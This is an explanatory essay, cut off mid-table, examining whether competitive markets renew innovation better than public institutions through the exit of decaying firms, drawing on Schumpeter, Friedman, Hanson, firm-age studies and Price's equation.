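# Does market competition renew innovation better than public institutions do, and what follows for AI developers?

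## What does the argument claim?

Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for growth in which new products and firms displace old ones. A long-standing argument uses the idea to explain why competitive markets should keep innovating for longer than public institutions, which a state owns or mainly funds, such as a public university. On this view, every organisation gets worse at its work over time. A declining firm loses money and eventually disappears, and a newer firm takes its customers, whereas a declining government agency keeps its budget.

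Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations decay.
2. They can rarely reverse the decay from inside.
3. In competitive markets decayed firms disappear and better ones take their place.
4. Public institutions face no comparable removal.

Therefore competitive markets sustain innovation for longer than public institutions do.

Most leading developers of advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are private companies. If the argument holds, it therefore bears on proposals for governments to build such models themselves or to take over ownership or control of the companies. It also bears on companies that AI systems might one day staff.

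### The terms

Innovation here means inventing new products, methods or knowledge and successfully bringing them into use. For example, a baker develops a gluten-free loaf that people like, and the town starts eating it. According to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*, Schumpeter distinguished invention from innovation and held that the innovator needs as much skill and daring as the inventor. A definition that covers both suits comparisons with public bodies, because a university laboratory may invent something that a company then introduces.

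Organisational decay is a lasting loss of an organisation's ability to do its work or adapt, caused by its own age, size or past success. For example, a bakery has decayed if it became known for one white loaf and arranged its ovens, suppliers and staff so tightly around that loaf that it can no longer bake anything else. A poor year caused by expensive flour would not count as decay.

The old bakery is an incumbent, a firm already established in its market, and the shop that opens across the road is an entrant. Exit is the end of an organisation as an independent body, through bankruptcy, closure, merger or acquisition. Exits include both a bankrupt bakery and a thriving one sold to a national chain, so a count of exits is not a count of failures. Turnover is the replacement of existing organisations by new ones, as when the shop across the road ends up with all the old bakery's customers.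 The hazard rate is the chance that an organisation which has survived so far ends in the next period, usually a year. If a hundred bakeries are open on New Year's Day and eight of them are gone a year later, the hazard rate for that year is 8 percent.

A town's bread can improve because the worst bakeries shut (selection) or because existing ones learn to bake better (adaptation). The argument relies on selection because of its claim that organisations can rarely repair themselves.

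Exit is easy to confuse with staff turnover and with the ending of a programme inside a body that survives. Every clerk in a post office may retire or resign over thirty years while the post office carries on. The economist Milton Friedman, one of the argument's best-known advocates, confused exit with the ending of a programme. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that one could count on the fingers of one hand the government agencies that had ever disappeared. His example was Postal Savings, a scheme under which Americans kept deposits at the Post Office. The law capped its interest at 2 percent, which was attractive in the Depression, when safety mattered most, and deposits grew very large. Once market rates rose past 2 percent, people took their money out and the government let the scheme die. But the Post Office survived, so the scheme's end would not be counted in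 a tally of closed agencies. Firms also drop product lines and replace managers all the time without exiting.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Why Government is the Problem*, Friedman (1993) contrasts markets with government by imagining the same people starting the same enterprise twice, once privately and once in government, with the same poor results. The private owners must spend their own money to continue, so they either make the enterprise work or close it. The officials can say that it failed because it was too small, and ask for more of the taxpayers' money. Friedman concludes that a failed private enterprise closes unless it can get a subsidy, whereas "if a government enterprise fails, it is expanded." He thought officials were no lazier or more selfish than managers, and he told the Academy of Achievement that government initiatives may be just as good as private ones. The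 trouble, he said, was "the absence of any mechanism for recognizing error."

His exception for subsidies deserves more attention than he gave it. It makes the contrast a matter of degree, because a firm with a patient enough backer can also keep failing for years.

The management theorist Peter Drucker had reached a similar view of government by 1969. In an essay from that year, excerpted in Downsizing Government's *The Sickness of Government* (2013), he complained that new agencies soon "become ends in themselves", with their own constituency and a presumed right to public money. O'Reilly's *The Daily Drucker* includes his claim that "the strongest argument for private enterprise is the function of loss." He thought business was the only social institution that existed mainly to innovate, and that the others had begun as ways to prevent or slow change.

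On decay itself there is a much-quoted sentence by the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he treated firms and other organisations as "permanently and randomly subject to decline and decay", however good the institutions around them; Auerbach, in *Albert O. Hirschman*, quotes the passage. "Randomly" is an awkward word for the argument. If decay strikes at random, an old organisation is no likelier to suffer from it than a young one. (Hirschman's "exit" is also something else, the departure of dissatisfied customers or members, and he thought that their complaints could sometimes put an organisation right.)

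In *Private Enterprise vs. Government Control*, a preliminary working paper, Pelikan (1985) agreed with the economist Richard Nelson that modern economics had no substantial argument for private enterprise as the best way to organise production. Pelikan thought this was because economists had compared how different systems run their existing organisations, when they should have compared how those systems create and destroy organisations.

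### Schumpeter's two views

Pelikan was paraphrasing Schumpeter's *Creative Destruction* (1950), which first appeared in 1942 in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Schumpeter complained that economists had focused on the wrong kind of competition. In the long run, he argued, a small shopkeeper has much more to fear from department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets than from another shop of the same type. Competition from a new product, technology or form of organisation threatens a firm's existence and not just its margins. Schumpeter thought it far more effective than ordinary price competition, and compared the difference to that between a bombardment and forcing a door. He added that one has to judge this process over decades, because a system that wastes opportunities at every moment may still do better in the long run.

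Parts of Schumpeter's account fit the four premises badly. He wrote that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks", meaning that a firm may behave well merely because an entrant could appear. A firm that reforms itself for fear of an entrant adapts without any firm exiting. If that is common, much of the renewal in markets comes from the self-repair that the argument treats as rare. Schumpeter also accepted that competition kills some firms that could have lived on "vigorously and usefully" had they survived one particular storm, so the firms that exit are not reliably the decayed ones.

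Schumpeter's view of who innovates changed over his career. In *The Theory of Economic Development*, which came out in English in 1934, the innovators were mostly entrepreneurs with new firms. By 1942 he saw them as large established companies. Economists now call the two views Schumpeter Mark I and Schumpeter Mark II, labels that *Technological Regimes* credits to Christopher Freeman. They correspond to Sidney Winter's entrepreneurial regime, in which new innovative firms can enter easily, and his routinised regime, in which conditions favour innovation by incumbents.

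Schumpeter argued that developing something new takes long investment while conditions keep shifting, and that few firms would attempt it if rivals could copy the result at once. Firms therefore need patents, secrecy or temporary market power. He compared these protections to brakes, which allow a car to travel faster than it otherwise would. Big companies could also afford research departments, whose staff made their living by finding improvements. He concluded that the large firm had become the "most powerful engine" of progress, and that perfect competition was inferior to it. In American carmaking, one of his examples, many firms entered the industry after about 1916, most had gone by 1925, and the three most successful had over 80 percent of sales. He believed these three stayed under pressure because new competitors would enter if they stopped improving their cars.

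This complicates the argument, since these incumbents go on innovating for many years, partly because competition among them is limited. Schumpeter also did not draw Friedman's contrast with the state. He thought a rational private manager and a rational socialist one would make much the same calculation about when to scrap old machinery for a better method.

Creative destruction has since become a formal theory. In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded half of the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their theory of sustained growth through creative destruction. John Hassler, who chaired the prize committee, warned that economies could fall back into stagnation unless they uphold the mechanisms behind it, as INOMICS's *Econ Awards* (2025) reported. The prize honours a theory of growth and is not evidence on whether market competition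 renews innovation better than public institutions do.

### Hanson on rot

The widest version of the argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he sorts systems into those that accumulate improvements and those that decay. He thinks software is the best-understood case. As programmers add features and adjust to new hardware, they tend to tie together parts that used to be separate, so each later change takes more work. They can refactor, or clean up the overall structure, but this only delays the decay, and owners almost always end up discarding a large system and having it rewritten from scratch. Hanson sees a similar pattern in law. Legal systems grow complicated and interlocked, and once in a while a ruler such as Justinian has them simplified. He thinks individual firms and empires rot too, but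 that the biosphere as a whole keeps improving, as do industries in which many diverse firms compete.

An industry can therefore get better while every firm in it gets worse. Hanson applied this idea to government in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He suggested that agencies may be losing their ability to function yet survive because they face less competition and because critics can rarely point to anything concrete enough to build a coalition for closing them.

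International organisations and a shared outlook among policy-makers have been making national rules more alike in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. Hanson ends the essay by asking whether this growing system of global governance resembles an open field of competitors, or is more like a single firm, a legal code or a heavily regulated industry. He offers rot as one more consideration to weigh with the known costs and benefits of global governance, and does not claim to have shown that a world government would decay.

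Hanson separates many competitors from a single organisation, rather than private from public. A private monopoly would rot. In his Overcoming Bias essay, he says the same of industries with very few dominant firms, arguing that they innovate much less, which contradicts Schumpeter's example of three carmakers. Public universities that compete for students and staff might improve. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that governments have usually had rivals at a larger scale and often use competition internally.

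### How each premise could fail

Each of the four premises is a claim about facts, and any one of them could be false while the others were true.

One premise of the argument is that organisations decay. Hanson's evidence is that older firms grow more slowly, but slow growth is weak evidence about innovation. A bakery that already sells to everyone in town will stop growing however inventive it is. The premise would be doubtful if older organisations, given the same resources, produced new things as often as younger ones and of the same quality. It would also be doubtful if most apparent decline were only the end of a lucky period, since people tend to notice organisations at their peak.

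The claim that organisations rarely reverse their own decay would be false if many recovered under new leaders or after a reorganisation, and stayed recovered. Friedman's example of the International Monetary Fund is ambiguous. Governments set up the Fund to administer fixed exchange rates, and after that system collapsed in 1971, it began financing poorer countries. Friedman thought the Fund should have closed, but instead it expanded. A less hostile observer might call this adaptation. Choosing between these interpretations requires judging how well the Fund did its new job, and Friedman thought it did more harm than good.

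Markets might also fail to remove the right firms. Hanson told Callard, in Minds Almost Meeting, that firms become less flexible with age and slowly get weeded out. Yet the Overcoming Bias essay cites a 2015 study by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues which found that the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age. For premodern states, he cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that age did bring decay. Both statements about firms could be true, for instance if an old firm's savings and reputation make up for its inflexibility. Still, a death rate that does not vary with age removes the argument's simplest support. It would be stronger evidence against the premise if firms that went bankrupt or closed had been no less innovative than the survivors, or if entrants were no better than the firms they displaced.

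The premise about public institutions would be false if governments closed agencies about as often as firms close, and closed the worst ones sooner. It would also be false if closure were as rare as Friedman believed but budget cuts, the ending of programmes and staff turnover had the same effect. All of this is hard to measure. On Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson wondered whether anyone could tell how well the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had handled the pandemic, and Callard asked what one would compare it with.

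Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. The premises concern which organisations survive, and the survivors are not necessarily the most original. Callard said that fierce competition for graduate places, jobs and journal space in academic philosophy had made candidates and papers look alike. The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to exit. Even if no organisation ever decayed, markets might innovate more than public bodies because profits attract inventive people. Testing the conclusion therefore also requires direct comparisons of public and private bodies that do similar work.

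## Do organisations get worse at innovating as they age?

Old companies tend to be large and to have survived because something they once did worked. If they innovate less than young ones, the cause could be their age, their size or their past success. If size is the cause, a company could avoid the decline by staying small, so organisations would not inevitably decay as they age.

### How decay might work

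Successful firms have more to lose from experiments than new ones do. Suppose a town's old bakery sells £2,000 of white bread a day. If it closes for a day to try out rye, it loses £2,000 and annoys its customers. A baker who opened last week and has no customers yet loses almost nothing. The old bakery may know more about rye, but on any given day it does better to bake white bread. This does no harm while tastes stay the same, but if the town slowly goes off white bread, the old bakery ends up in trouble without having made a mistake on any particular day. Its owners may not mind, because investors with shares in both bakeries can let the old one earn what it still can and leave the risks to the new one. Clayton Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) made a version of this account famous, in which established firms concentrate on their best customers and entrants get a foothold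 at the cheap end of the market. None of this depends on age, since a two-year-old firm with a hit product is in the same position.

Growth brings other problems. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so people in a big organisation cannot all talk to one another. Layers of managers relay information instead, but each layer passes on a shortened and often more flattering version. Growth also weakens the incentive to make products succeed. If a product fails, everyone in a firm of five loses their job, but most employees in a firm of fifty thousand will hardly notice. Their pay and promotion depend far more on what their colleagues think of them, so they gain more by competing with colleagues than by competing with other firms.

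This affects middle managers most, because their contribution is so hard to measure. A sales clerk can be judged by sales, but there is no similar figure for a manager who coordinates four other managers. Promotion therefore tends to go to people who work at getting promoted, and they favour allies who do the same. On this account, office politics increases as an organisation grows and ages, and reversing it requires removing many people. The damage may also appear late, because a firm with a good product can support many unproductive people for years. But political managers may not always win, since competent managers have good reason to want their results measured.

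Organisations could get worse with age simply because some problems never get solved. 250bpm's *Institutional Senescence*, a 2020 blog essay, describes a hypothetical institution that fixes its problems as they come up, except those where nobody gains by acting alone (bad Nash equilibria, in game theory). Each is a small nuisance, but they accumulate until the institution barely works. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about countries in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). The longer a society stays stable, the more groups organise to lobby for a larger share of existing wealth, and their deals slow the adoption of new methods. Applying this to a firm requires treating its departments or unions as the interest groups.

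The blog essay considers planned endings as a remedy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, develops them in temporary working groups with fixed tasks. The organisation continues after each group ends.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organisations become harder to change as they get older and larger. In their theory of structural inertia, customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organisations become reliable by repeating the same procedures, and people find it hard to change procedures they have repeated for years.

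Old firms might also be rigid because the flexible ones disappeared, even if no firm became more rigid with age. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove within a formal theory that selection favours inertia, and that the median organisation in a population without newcomers becomes more rigid over time. If this holds for real firms, we can't count on exit to remove the rigid ones, and the supply of new entrants matters more.

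*How institutions decay* (Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, 2024) examines decay that needs no outside cause such as a budget cut. It starts from a psychological theory in which one of three aims dominates a person's attention at any moment: feeling good now, gaining money or status, or doing the right thing. On this theory, doing the right thing is the weakest aim and needs constant support from what colleagues visibly do. An organisation can lose that support in three ways. Its members may stop believing in its goals. They may still believe in the goals but give up on them, perhaps because they feel unfairly treated or think the goals unattainable. Or badly designed bonuses and targets may turn their attention to money. Since people learn what is normal by watching one another, a few lapses can spread.

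Their cases come from business, charities and the public sector. At a marketing company that grew from 12 to over 30 employees in three years, staff who had worked long hours without extra pay came to see the chief executive as a hypocrite. At the Dutch housing corporation Rochdale, a director who held the post for 19 years had the organisation pay for his Maserati, and later received a prison sentence for fraud. An organisation's age seems to explain little in any of these cases. Growth triggered the trouble at the marketing company, the problem at Rochdale was one man's long tenure, and Enron, another of their examples, collapsed only 16 years after the merger that created it. The cases illustrate the theory without testing it, and they have more to do with honesty and effort than with innovation.

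### Do older firms exit more often?

If age weakened firms badly enough, old firms should exit at a higher rate than young ones. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which Hanson cites in his essay on rot, is one of the largest tests of this. It covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and counts a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a database of company accounts, and as dead when it stopped. Companies of all ages died at roughly the same rate, and half of a group typically disappeared within about ten years.

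With a constant hazard rate λ, the share of companies surviving after *t* years is e^(−λt). If half survive ten years, λ is ln 2 / 10, or about 6.9 percent a year. The share that disappears each year is slightly lower, at 6.7 percent, because the group shrinks during the year. Of 1,000 companies, 500 would be left after ten years, 250 after twenty and 125 after thirty. A company that had been on the stock market for thirty years would be as likely to last another ten as one that joined last year.

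The estimated half-life depends on how companies that were still alive when the data ended are counted. Leaving them out makes companies' lives look shorter than they are and gives a half-life of 7.0 years. Three methods that include them give 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years.

Most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1 percent of them, bankruptcies for 4.5 percent and liquidations for 3.5 percent. Another 15.2 percent of the companies became unlisted. Daepp and colleagues also analysed mergers and acquisitions separately from deaths in which the organisation itself ended, and found a roughly constant rate for each. However, they measure a company's age from when its sales first appear in the database, so a firm that opened in 1900 and joined the stock market in 1980 counts as new in 1980.

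A constant hazard rate does not rule out decay. A firm can stop innovating and still survive for decades by selling the same soft drink at a profit. A constant rate across a mix of frail and sturdy firms could also hide the fact that each firm is getting weaker. Suppose that 50 out of 100 firms are frail, with a 12 percent chance of exit each year, and the other 50 are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance, so the average is 7 percent. After ten years most of the frail firms have gone, and if no firm's own risk has changed, the average will have dropped to about 4.5 percent. If it is still 7 percent, the survivors must have become more likely to exit.

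Some evidence suggests that the hazard rate is not constant. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if it stayed at about 10 percent a year, none of a hundred million companies should last 200 years. Several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted much longer. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Such firms may differ from listed companies, or the risk may fall for the few that get very old.

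### Growth and market value

Firms' growth slows as they age, but they can keep getting better at what they do for decades. *Firm age, productivity, and intangible capital*, by Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi, studied Japanese firms between 1995 and 2015. Sales grew fastest in young firms, and average growth fell to zero about 30 to 40 years after a firm's start. But physical productivity, roughly how much a firm produces from given inputs, kept rising until about age 30. Much of the growth came from organisational capital, the know-how built into the way a firm works.

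Navaretti et al. found that young manufacturers in France, Italy and Spain grew faster than old ones, especially among the fastest growers, but were just as likely to shrink. On this evidence, old firms are much less likely than young ones to grow rapidly.

Investors seem to expect firms to get worse at innovating as they age. In *Limited Managerial Attention and Corporate Aging*, Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli (2013) tracked Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A high ratio means investors expect the firm to do more than run what it already owns. The ratio fell by roughly 1 percent a year in firms that had been on the stock market for more than five years. After adjustment for industry and year, only 30 percent of firms ever exceeded their highest ratio from their first four years on the market.

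Loderer and colleagues explain the fall by the limited time of the chief executive. She has L hours to divide between new opportunities, which pay A if she makes the right decisions, and the existing business, which pays B. If she spends *e* hours on new opportunities, the firm can expect

p(e) × A + r(L − e) × B,

where p and r are her chances of deciding correctly in each activity. More hours improve those chances, but each extra hour helps less than the one before, so she does best to split her time until the last hour is worth the same in both. Once the firm has turned its early ideas into factories and shops, B has gone up and A has gone down, and she moves hours to the existing business. The firm then finds fewer opportunities, people who are good at finding them go elsewhere, and A falls again. This is the bakery's problem over again, with hours in place of pounds.

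The behaviour of older firms fits the theory fairly well. They ran their existing operations as efficiently as younger firms, spent less on research and investment, and paid out more to shareholders. *Firm age and performance* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2010) had found that profitability fell and costs rose as firms aged. Loderer and Waelchli suspected that insiders were partly to blame, because older firms had larger boards and paid their chief executives more. But the 2013 paper found no abnormal pay at older firms and little other support for that suspicion. The 2017 version, *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities*, puts more weight on the formal, inflexible structures that firms adopt to run existing assets well.

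Loderer and colleagues found that the ratio fell more slowly with age in competitive industries, and that the age effect shrank after large cuts in import tariffs brought in foreign rivals. Competition thus seems to keep old firms looking for new things without replacing them, much as Schumpeter thought when he wrote that it disciplines firms before it attacks them. The threat of takeover had the opposite effect, as the ratio fell more slowly with age at firms incorporated in US states that passed laws making takeovers harder. The researchers think this is because managers who fear a takeover concentrate on results that outsiders can easily see. Takeovers are one way markets remove declining firms, so if the threat of one speeds up the decline, that is a problem for the argument that markets renew innovation better.

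### What older firms invent

Tobin's q reflects investors' expectations. Patents measure innovation more directly, although a patent doesn't show that anyone used the invention.

Sørensen and Stuart (2000), in *Aging, Obsolescence, and Organizational Innovation*, studied semiconductor and biotechnology patents and found that firms patented more as they aged, but that their inventions were less suited to the current demands of their industries. AcaWiki's summary of the study adds that the results take account of firm size. Older firms built more on their own previous patents, tended to refine older technology, and had less influence on what other firms invented next.

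Later studies of listed American companies support this. Balasubramanian and Lee (2008), in *Firm age and innovation*, found that the technical quality of patents fell with a firm's age, and fell more in technologically active fields. A 10 percent rise in research intensity increased a firm's market value, but each additional year of age reduced that gain by over 3 percent. *Age of U.S. public firms, proximity to the past patent portfolio* traces part of the age effect to firms that keep patenting in the same technical areas. Firms whose new patents were closer to their past ones produced more inventions, but of lower quality.

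Size has an effect of its own. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), a report for the US Small Business Administration, divided listed firms at the median age and the median number of employees. It then compared how many citations their patents received for each dollar of accumulated research spending. If old, large firms score 1, the report's ratios give these scores:

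| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Young firms | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Old firms | 2.05 | 1 |

Old firms score roughly half as high as young ones, large firms score roughly half as high as small ones, and the two effects multiply. The true gap is probably smaller, because large firms may do more research that never leads to a patent, and a small firm usually needs at least one very good idea to list on the stock market.

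Whether a narrower range of inventions counts as decay depends on how the firm's industry is changing. In a stable industry, refining an old product may be the most useful thing a firm can do. The losses from narrowing should be largest when the industry moves away from that product, and Balasubramanian and Lee's result on active fields is consistent with that.

### When a technology demands a new way of working

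Old carmakers fitted one hardware improvement after another into their existing systems, but then had great difficulty with software. In *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that old firms can adopt a new technology that suits their existing way of working, but struggle with one that does not. In their account, making car hardware rewards attention to detail and preventing errors, while software needs more flexibility and creativity.

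The researchers first tested whether old firms are bad at new technology. They collected 10,876 twentieth-century inventions from the titles of Wikipedia articles. A language model then judged whether the company most successful at first bringing each one to market was less than ten years old at the time. Old firms' share of the successes was somewhat comparable to their share of employment, which is around 80 percent. DuPont was more than 100 years old when it brought out nylon, and Apple was 31 when it released the iPhone. New firms did best with cars, aircraft and semiconductors, though. The model's judgements are weak evidence, and it could not reach one in every case, but the count does not support the idea that old firms generally miss new technologies.

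Business schools usually explain these cases by fit. Nylon resembled the rayon that DuPont already made, whereas discount airlines depended on volume and traditional airlines on margins. But these explanations rely on hindsight, because anyone who knows that DuPont succeeded can find a resemblance. Crouzet and colleagues therefore modelled how poor fit causes harm and developed a way to measure it before the outcome is known.

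In the model, a firm has an old business and wants to add a new one. The old business has run into many problems over the years. Each time, the firm paid to solve the problem and could write a rule so that the same problem would cost nothing in future. Older firms have had more time to do this and so have more rules, up to some limit. When the new business runs into a problem of its own, it proposes a solution, and the managers of the old business object with probability |Δ|, which stands for the difference in working style between the two. After each objection a committee has to justify the solution against the existing rules, and this takes longer if there are more of them. If γ is the time that a committee needs, the managers of the new business have only

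η = 1 − γ|Δ|

of their time left for producing anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.1 at a young firm and 0.5 at an old one. If the working styles are nearly the same, with |Δ| at 0.05, the young firm loses 0.5 percent of its managers' time and the old firm 2.5 percent, which hardly matters. If |Δ| is 0.4, the young firm loses 4 percent and the old one 20 percent, so the old firm will build a smaller new business and grow more slowly. Its rules still save the old business money, so they were not a mistake. The model assumes that the firm cannot keep the two businesses apart, because they share things like IT, factories and a personnel department. A firm that separated them completely would avoid the loss.

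Crouzet and colleagues used employees' reviews of their own companies to check whether older firms have more rules. They used a language model to identify reviews that mentioned the presence or the lack of rules, then subtracted the share of reviews mentioning a lack from the share mentioning their presence. They did the same with complaints about too many meetings, committees and layers of approval. Both measures rose strongly with the age of the company. The comparison adjusts for the year of the review but not for company size, so some of the increase may be due to size rather than age.

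Crouzet and colleagues measured differences in working style across industries using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that scores each occupation from 1 to 5 on 16 traits, such as independence, stress tolerance and attention to detail. They defined an industry's style as the average of these scores over everyone who works in it. They then used the text of new patents to predict how each industry's mix of occupations would change in the next five years. An occupation tends to shrink when new patents resemble its routine tasks and to grow when they resemble its non-routine ones. The distance between an industry's current style and its predicted style is their measure of how far new technology will change the way people work there. The measure covers 2003 to 2019 and misses any change in working style that leaves the mix of occupations as it was.

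They tested the hypothesis on three sets of data. Venture capital, which goes to young firms, was higher in industries with a larger predicted change. An increase of one standard deviation in the predicted change went with about 0.3 log points more investment, or between 31 and 39 percent. Crouzet and colleagues write that the sheer volume of new technology did not matter. That is slightly too strong. The total number of patents made no significant difference, but industries with more breakthrough patents did attract significantly more venture capital. (A breakthrough patent is one that differs from earlier patents and resembles many later ones.)

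Among listed companies, a larger predicted change was associated with higher market value and faster growth in sales and employment at young firms, but with lower market value and slower growth at old ones. The estimates imply that an increase of one standard deviation in predicted change added about 2 percentage points to a five-year-old firm's sales growth over the next five years and subtracted about 2.6 points from a fifty-year-old firm's. The effect turns from positive to negative at an age of about 13. The number of patents in the industry did not show this difference between young and old firms. The result held when the researchers controlled for firm size and difficulty raising money, so the difference seems to depend on age rather than size.

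These effects are modest. In the same estimates, a fifty-year-old firm in an industry with average predicted change grew about 25 points less over five years than a five-year-old firm of the same size. Clashes over working style may also account for some of that gap, but more ordinary causes, such as a saturated market, could explain much of it.

The third dataset, from the Census Bureau, also covers small private firms, but its usable ages stop at 25, so it cannot show what happens to a firm at 50. When the predicted change was larger, employment grew less at firms aged 16 to 20 than at firms aged 1 to 5, while firms aged 6 to 10 did no worse than the youngest. This broadens the evidence for the result, though the data count a corner shop in the same way as a technology start-up.

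All three tests use investment, value or growth as the outcome, so they show who gained from new technology, not who invented it. Even so, they support only a narrower version of the premise that organisations decay. Old firms lag when a technology requires a different way of working, but they mostly don't lag just because there is more new technology.

### Could it be luck running out?

A company usually needs some luck to reach its peak, so the years that follow tend to look worse even if the company has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For example, a bakery that wins the county prize this year will probably not win it next year, even if its baking is just as good.

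One reply is that a successful firm can spend its earnings on getting better. The prize-winning bakery can buy a better oven and hire the best apprentice in the county, which should raise its average. When its luck runs out, it should fall back only to that higher average. If advantages compounded like this everywhere, the first firms to get ahead would own everything by now. They do not, so something must be holding successful firms back, and it must get stronger as they grow.

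The reply assumes that advantages compound, and often they don't. A bakery runs out of new customers once it serves the whole town. The Japanese firms stopped growing when they were 30 or 40 years old, after decades of rising productivity. Spending more money is also a much more reliable way to produce more of a known product than to find a second good idea.

Leading firms can also lose their place without getting any worse at innovating. Suppose an incumbent has a 10 percent chance of making the next big advance in its industry, and each of its 90 rivals has a 1 percent chance. The incumbent is ten times as likely to make the advance as any one rival, but there is still a 90 percent chance that one of them will make it instead. The industry would therefore have a long succession of new leaders even if no firm's abilities ever declined.

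The pattern of a firm's decline can help distinguish luck from decay. A firm that had only been lucky should drop back soon after its peak and then level off. In the data of Loderer and colleagues, the decline persisted when they excluded firms younger than ten years, and when they measured age from incorporation rather than from stock market listing.

The finding that only 30 percent of firms ever beat their early best is also hard to explain by luck alone. If a firm's yearly values varied independently around a fixed average, the highest of 14 values would be equally likely to fall in any year, so the last ten years would have a 10 in 14 chance (71 percent) of beating the first four. This is only a rough guide, because real values carry over from one year to the next and some firms disappear before they have had ten more years, but 30 percent is far below 71 percent.

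Luck explains the results on working style even less well. Crouzet and colleagues found that old firms fell further behind in industries where new technology changes the kind of people a firm needs, but nothing about a lucky streak implies that it should end sooner in those industries.

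## How much does the replacement of failing firms add to innovation?

Even if firms decay, an industry can improve as long as better firms replace them. When a bad bakery closes, its customers, premises and best staff become available to better bakers. The remaining bakers may also try harder after watching a neighbour fail. But somebody still has to invent new kinds of bread, so the gain depends on which bakery closes and who opens next.

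Most of the evidence is about productivity, which is only loosely related to innovation. A bakery that buys the same fast oven as its neighbour becomes more productive without inventing anything, while one that spends a year developing a gluten-free loaf may produce less bread per hour that year. If the least productive bakery in town closes, average productivity rises even though the other bakeries change nothing.

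### Bankruptcy as a test

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen starts from an old puzzle. Economists credit competitive markets with allocating resources well, yet the firms in those markets run on orders from above. A company tells its cleaners which floors to mop instead of holding an auction among them. Branwen calls the market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine" because it compares offers that people have to think of first.

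He answers that planning and markets work at different speeds. Managers can use forecasts and internal measures, such as the number of daily users, to change course within days. But those measures can mislead them, since a company can gain users every month while losing money on each one. Bankruptcy is a much slower check but a more reliable one, because a firm that keeps spending more than it earns eventually runs out of money. This can take decades, as it did at the American retailer Sears.

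It is also very hard to learn from a bankruptcy. Branwen imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions about what to sell, where to rent and whom to hire, and get one bit of information, a single yes or no, about all of them together. If the firm fails, they cannot tell from the failure alone whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad. Strictly, a year's result provides less than one bit, because most firms survive most years. If 7 percent of firms exit in a year, finding out whether a particular firm did provides just over a third of a bit on average.

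With so little feedback, the only general method is to compare many firms and see which habits are more common among the survivors. Branwen likens this to evolutionary methods of training neural networks, in which researchers run thousands of slightly different networks and build the next version from their scores, without working out which differences helped. In a 2017 comparison he cites, methods that assigned credit to individual decisions, even crudely, needed only a third to a tenth as many trials as the evolutionary ones.

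Slow selection could still achieve a lot if good firms multiplied. Branwen argues that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that firms lack replication. When a successful company spins off a division, the new firm may have none of what made its parent good. Otherwise, he reasons, the descendants of one superb company would by now run every industry. He contrasts this with 30 game-playing agents that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2018. Each agent learned quickly from the points it scored during matches, while a slower process used match results to replace weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. Markets have no such copying step, at least while companies consist of people.

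Branwen somewhat overstates this point. A supermarket chain copies something when it opens its two-hundredth branch, and so does a rival that hires its managers. Branwen also writes that, apart from gains from new technology, the average corporation seems little more efficient than one of fifty years ago. He gives no measurement to support this, and new technology is most of what matters for innovation.

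Bankruptcy also tests whether a firm can pay its debts, not whether it innovates. An inventive firm can run out of cash a year before its product sells.

### A three-firm industry

Biologists have an equation that separates the effect of selection on a group from changes in its members. George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory, published it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that amounts to

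Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is any measurable trait, such as how innovative a firm is, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. The fitness w of a member is its share of the later group (counting its descendants, if it has any) divided by its share of the earlier group. Selection is Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive if members with more of the trait come to make up more of the group. E(w × Δz) is the average change within each line, weighted by fitness, which Gardner calls transmission. The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it is always true and can't be used to predict anything. It is useful because it separates selection from transmission, which are easy to confuse.

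Suppose an industry has three firms of equal size, with innovative quality of 10, 6 and 2, for an average of 6. Each firm that survives a period loses 1 point as it ages. If none exits, their quality falls to 9, 5 and 1 after one period, and the average falls to 5. All of the decline comes from aging, because without exits there is no selection.

Now suppose the worst firm exits. The other two each grow from a third of the industry to half of it, so w is 1.5 for each of them and 0 for the worst firm. The selection term is (15 + 9 + 0)/3 − 6 = 2. The transmission term is still −1, so the average rises from 6 to 7.

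Price's equation has no term for an entrant, because it traces every member of the later group back to exactly one member of the earlier group. The entrant has to be added separately. If its quality is 7, the average stays at 7, so in this case exit produced the whole improvement and the entrant merely matched the survivors. Other combinations turn out differently:

| Who exits | Quality of entrant | Average afterwards |
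|---|---|---|
| No firm | No entrant | 5 |
| The worst firm | 7 | 7 |
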